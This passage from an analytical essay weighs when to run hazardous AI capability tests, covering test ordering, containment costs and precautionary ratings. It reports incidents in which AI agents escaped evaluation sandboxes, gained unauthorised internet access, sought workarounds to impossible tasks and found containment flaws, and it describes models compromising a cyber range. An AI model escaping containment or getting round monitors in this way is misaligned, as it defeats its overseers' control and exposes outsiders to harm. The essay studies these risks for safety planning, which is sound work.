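When each result is useful in itself, a hazardous test also tends to belong late, because an accident in the last test cannot prevent any of the others. Weitzman gives the example of a machine that digs gold from one mine after another and may break down after each. The best order starts with the mine that has the most gold relative to the chance of a breakdown. Suppose evidence about cyber misuse is worth 3 and collecting it has a 2 per cent chance of ending all testing, while evidence about manipulation is worth 1 and has a 0.1 per cent chance. The ratios are 150 and 1,000, so manipulation goes first. This order yields 3.997 on average,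 only slightly more than the 3.98 from the reverse order.

### What better containment is worth

Suppose better containment cuts the chance of an accident in A's test from 2 to 0.2 per cent. Before counting the cost of the containment, A's reservation value recovers to 3.81 and A returns to second place. A stays there as long as the containment adds less than about 0.33 to the cost of each test, a limit higher than the original fee of 0.25. If it adds more than that limit, a team that could choose whether to test would again leave A untested.

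Some precautions take little effort. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, to tell the model exactly what it may attack, and to have a monitor that can end a run. It also asks them to check that each task can be solved, because agents often look for other ways to complete an impossible task. In the July attack, 93 per cent of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed with one another came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. An impossible task gives no evidence about a model's ability, so removing it reduces the risk without losing information. But some unsolved tasks are only very hard, and solving one of those would show that a model is unusually capable.

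Running fewer trials also lowers the chance of an accident. If every trial carries the same risk, a rule that stops testing early, such as Pilditch's, lowers that chance roughly in proportion to the number of trials it avoids.

Other precautions reduce what the test can show. After the attack, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the set-up and instructions used in ChatGPT. A test under those conditions measures the product but not what an attacker could do with the model after getting round its protections. Cutting off the internet can make a test less realistic, and Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

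Developers can also overestimate their containment. Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it had agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed those flaws, but three weeks later METR and Redwood Research reported others from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched all the reported flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this. A team that has paid for containment designed to bring q down to 0.2 per cent should therefore test the containment before using that figure.

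### Precaution and the evidence it gives up

The earlier example had a danger that is either present or absent, a loss L of 100, a safeguard cost s of 10 and a test cost c of 2. Testing is worthwhile in that example if the probability of danger is between 0.022 and 0.8. If the test also has a 2 per cent chance of causing outsiders a loss of 200, the expected harm of 4 raises c to 6, and testing is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is between 0.067 and 0.4.

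This calculation assumes that a harmless model is as likely to cause an accident as a dangerous one. If only a dangerous model can cause one, and does so with probability q, testing pays when

c/(L − s − qH) < p < (s − c)/(s + qH)

With the same numbers, the range is 0.023 to 0.57. The lower limit hardly changes, so the hazard is a weak reason to leave a probably safe model untested. It is a much stronger reason to skip the test for a probably dangerous model and give it a precautionary rating. The assumption fits OpenAI's models, which had to find unknown flaws to escape, but it fits Anthropic's incidents less well because those models used an open connection and basic techniques.

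Skipping the test does not remove all the danger. OpenAI's agents first gained unauthorised internet access during training in May, and the September incident also happened during training. The q in the formula should therefore include only the *extra* accident risk from the test. If a developer skips the test but lets its staff use the model without good containment, the same harm may happen later.

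People outside the company also learn little from a precautionary rating. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute published the results of a test on a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the attack's goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Without the Astra results, the latest evidence from that network would have been Sol's failures, which would have badly misled outsiders about its successors.

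The result was useful to people defending real networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, though it warned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The simulated network had no human defenders, for example. A misconfiguration also gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended, which shows that even a specialist institute can be wrong about its own test environment.

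The value of such evidence to outsiders should be counted along with the harm to them. In the example where a test has a 2 per cent chance of costing outsiders 200, the risk of an accident adds 4 to the test's expected cost. If outsiders would gain more than 4 from the result, that risk is not a good enough reason to skip the test. A developer has little incentive to count this harm or this benefit, and can't estimate either well.

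Delaying the test until the environment is secure can avoid much of this conflict. During its pause in work on Astra, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to more secure environments first, and later cyber tests still determined the model's rating within weeks. A developer that follows this order has to accept a delay and temporary restrictions, but it still gets the evidence.
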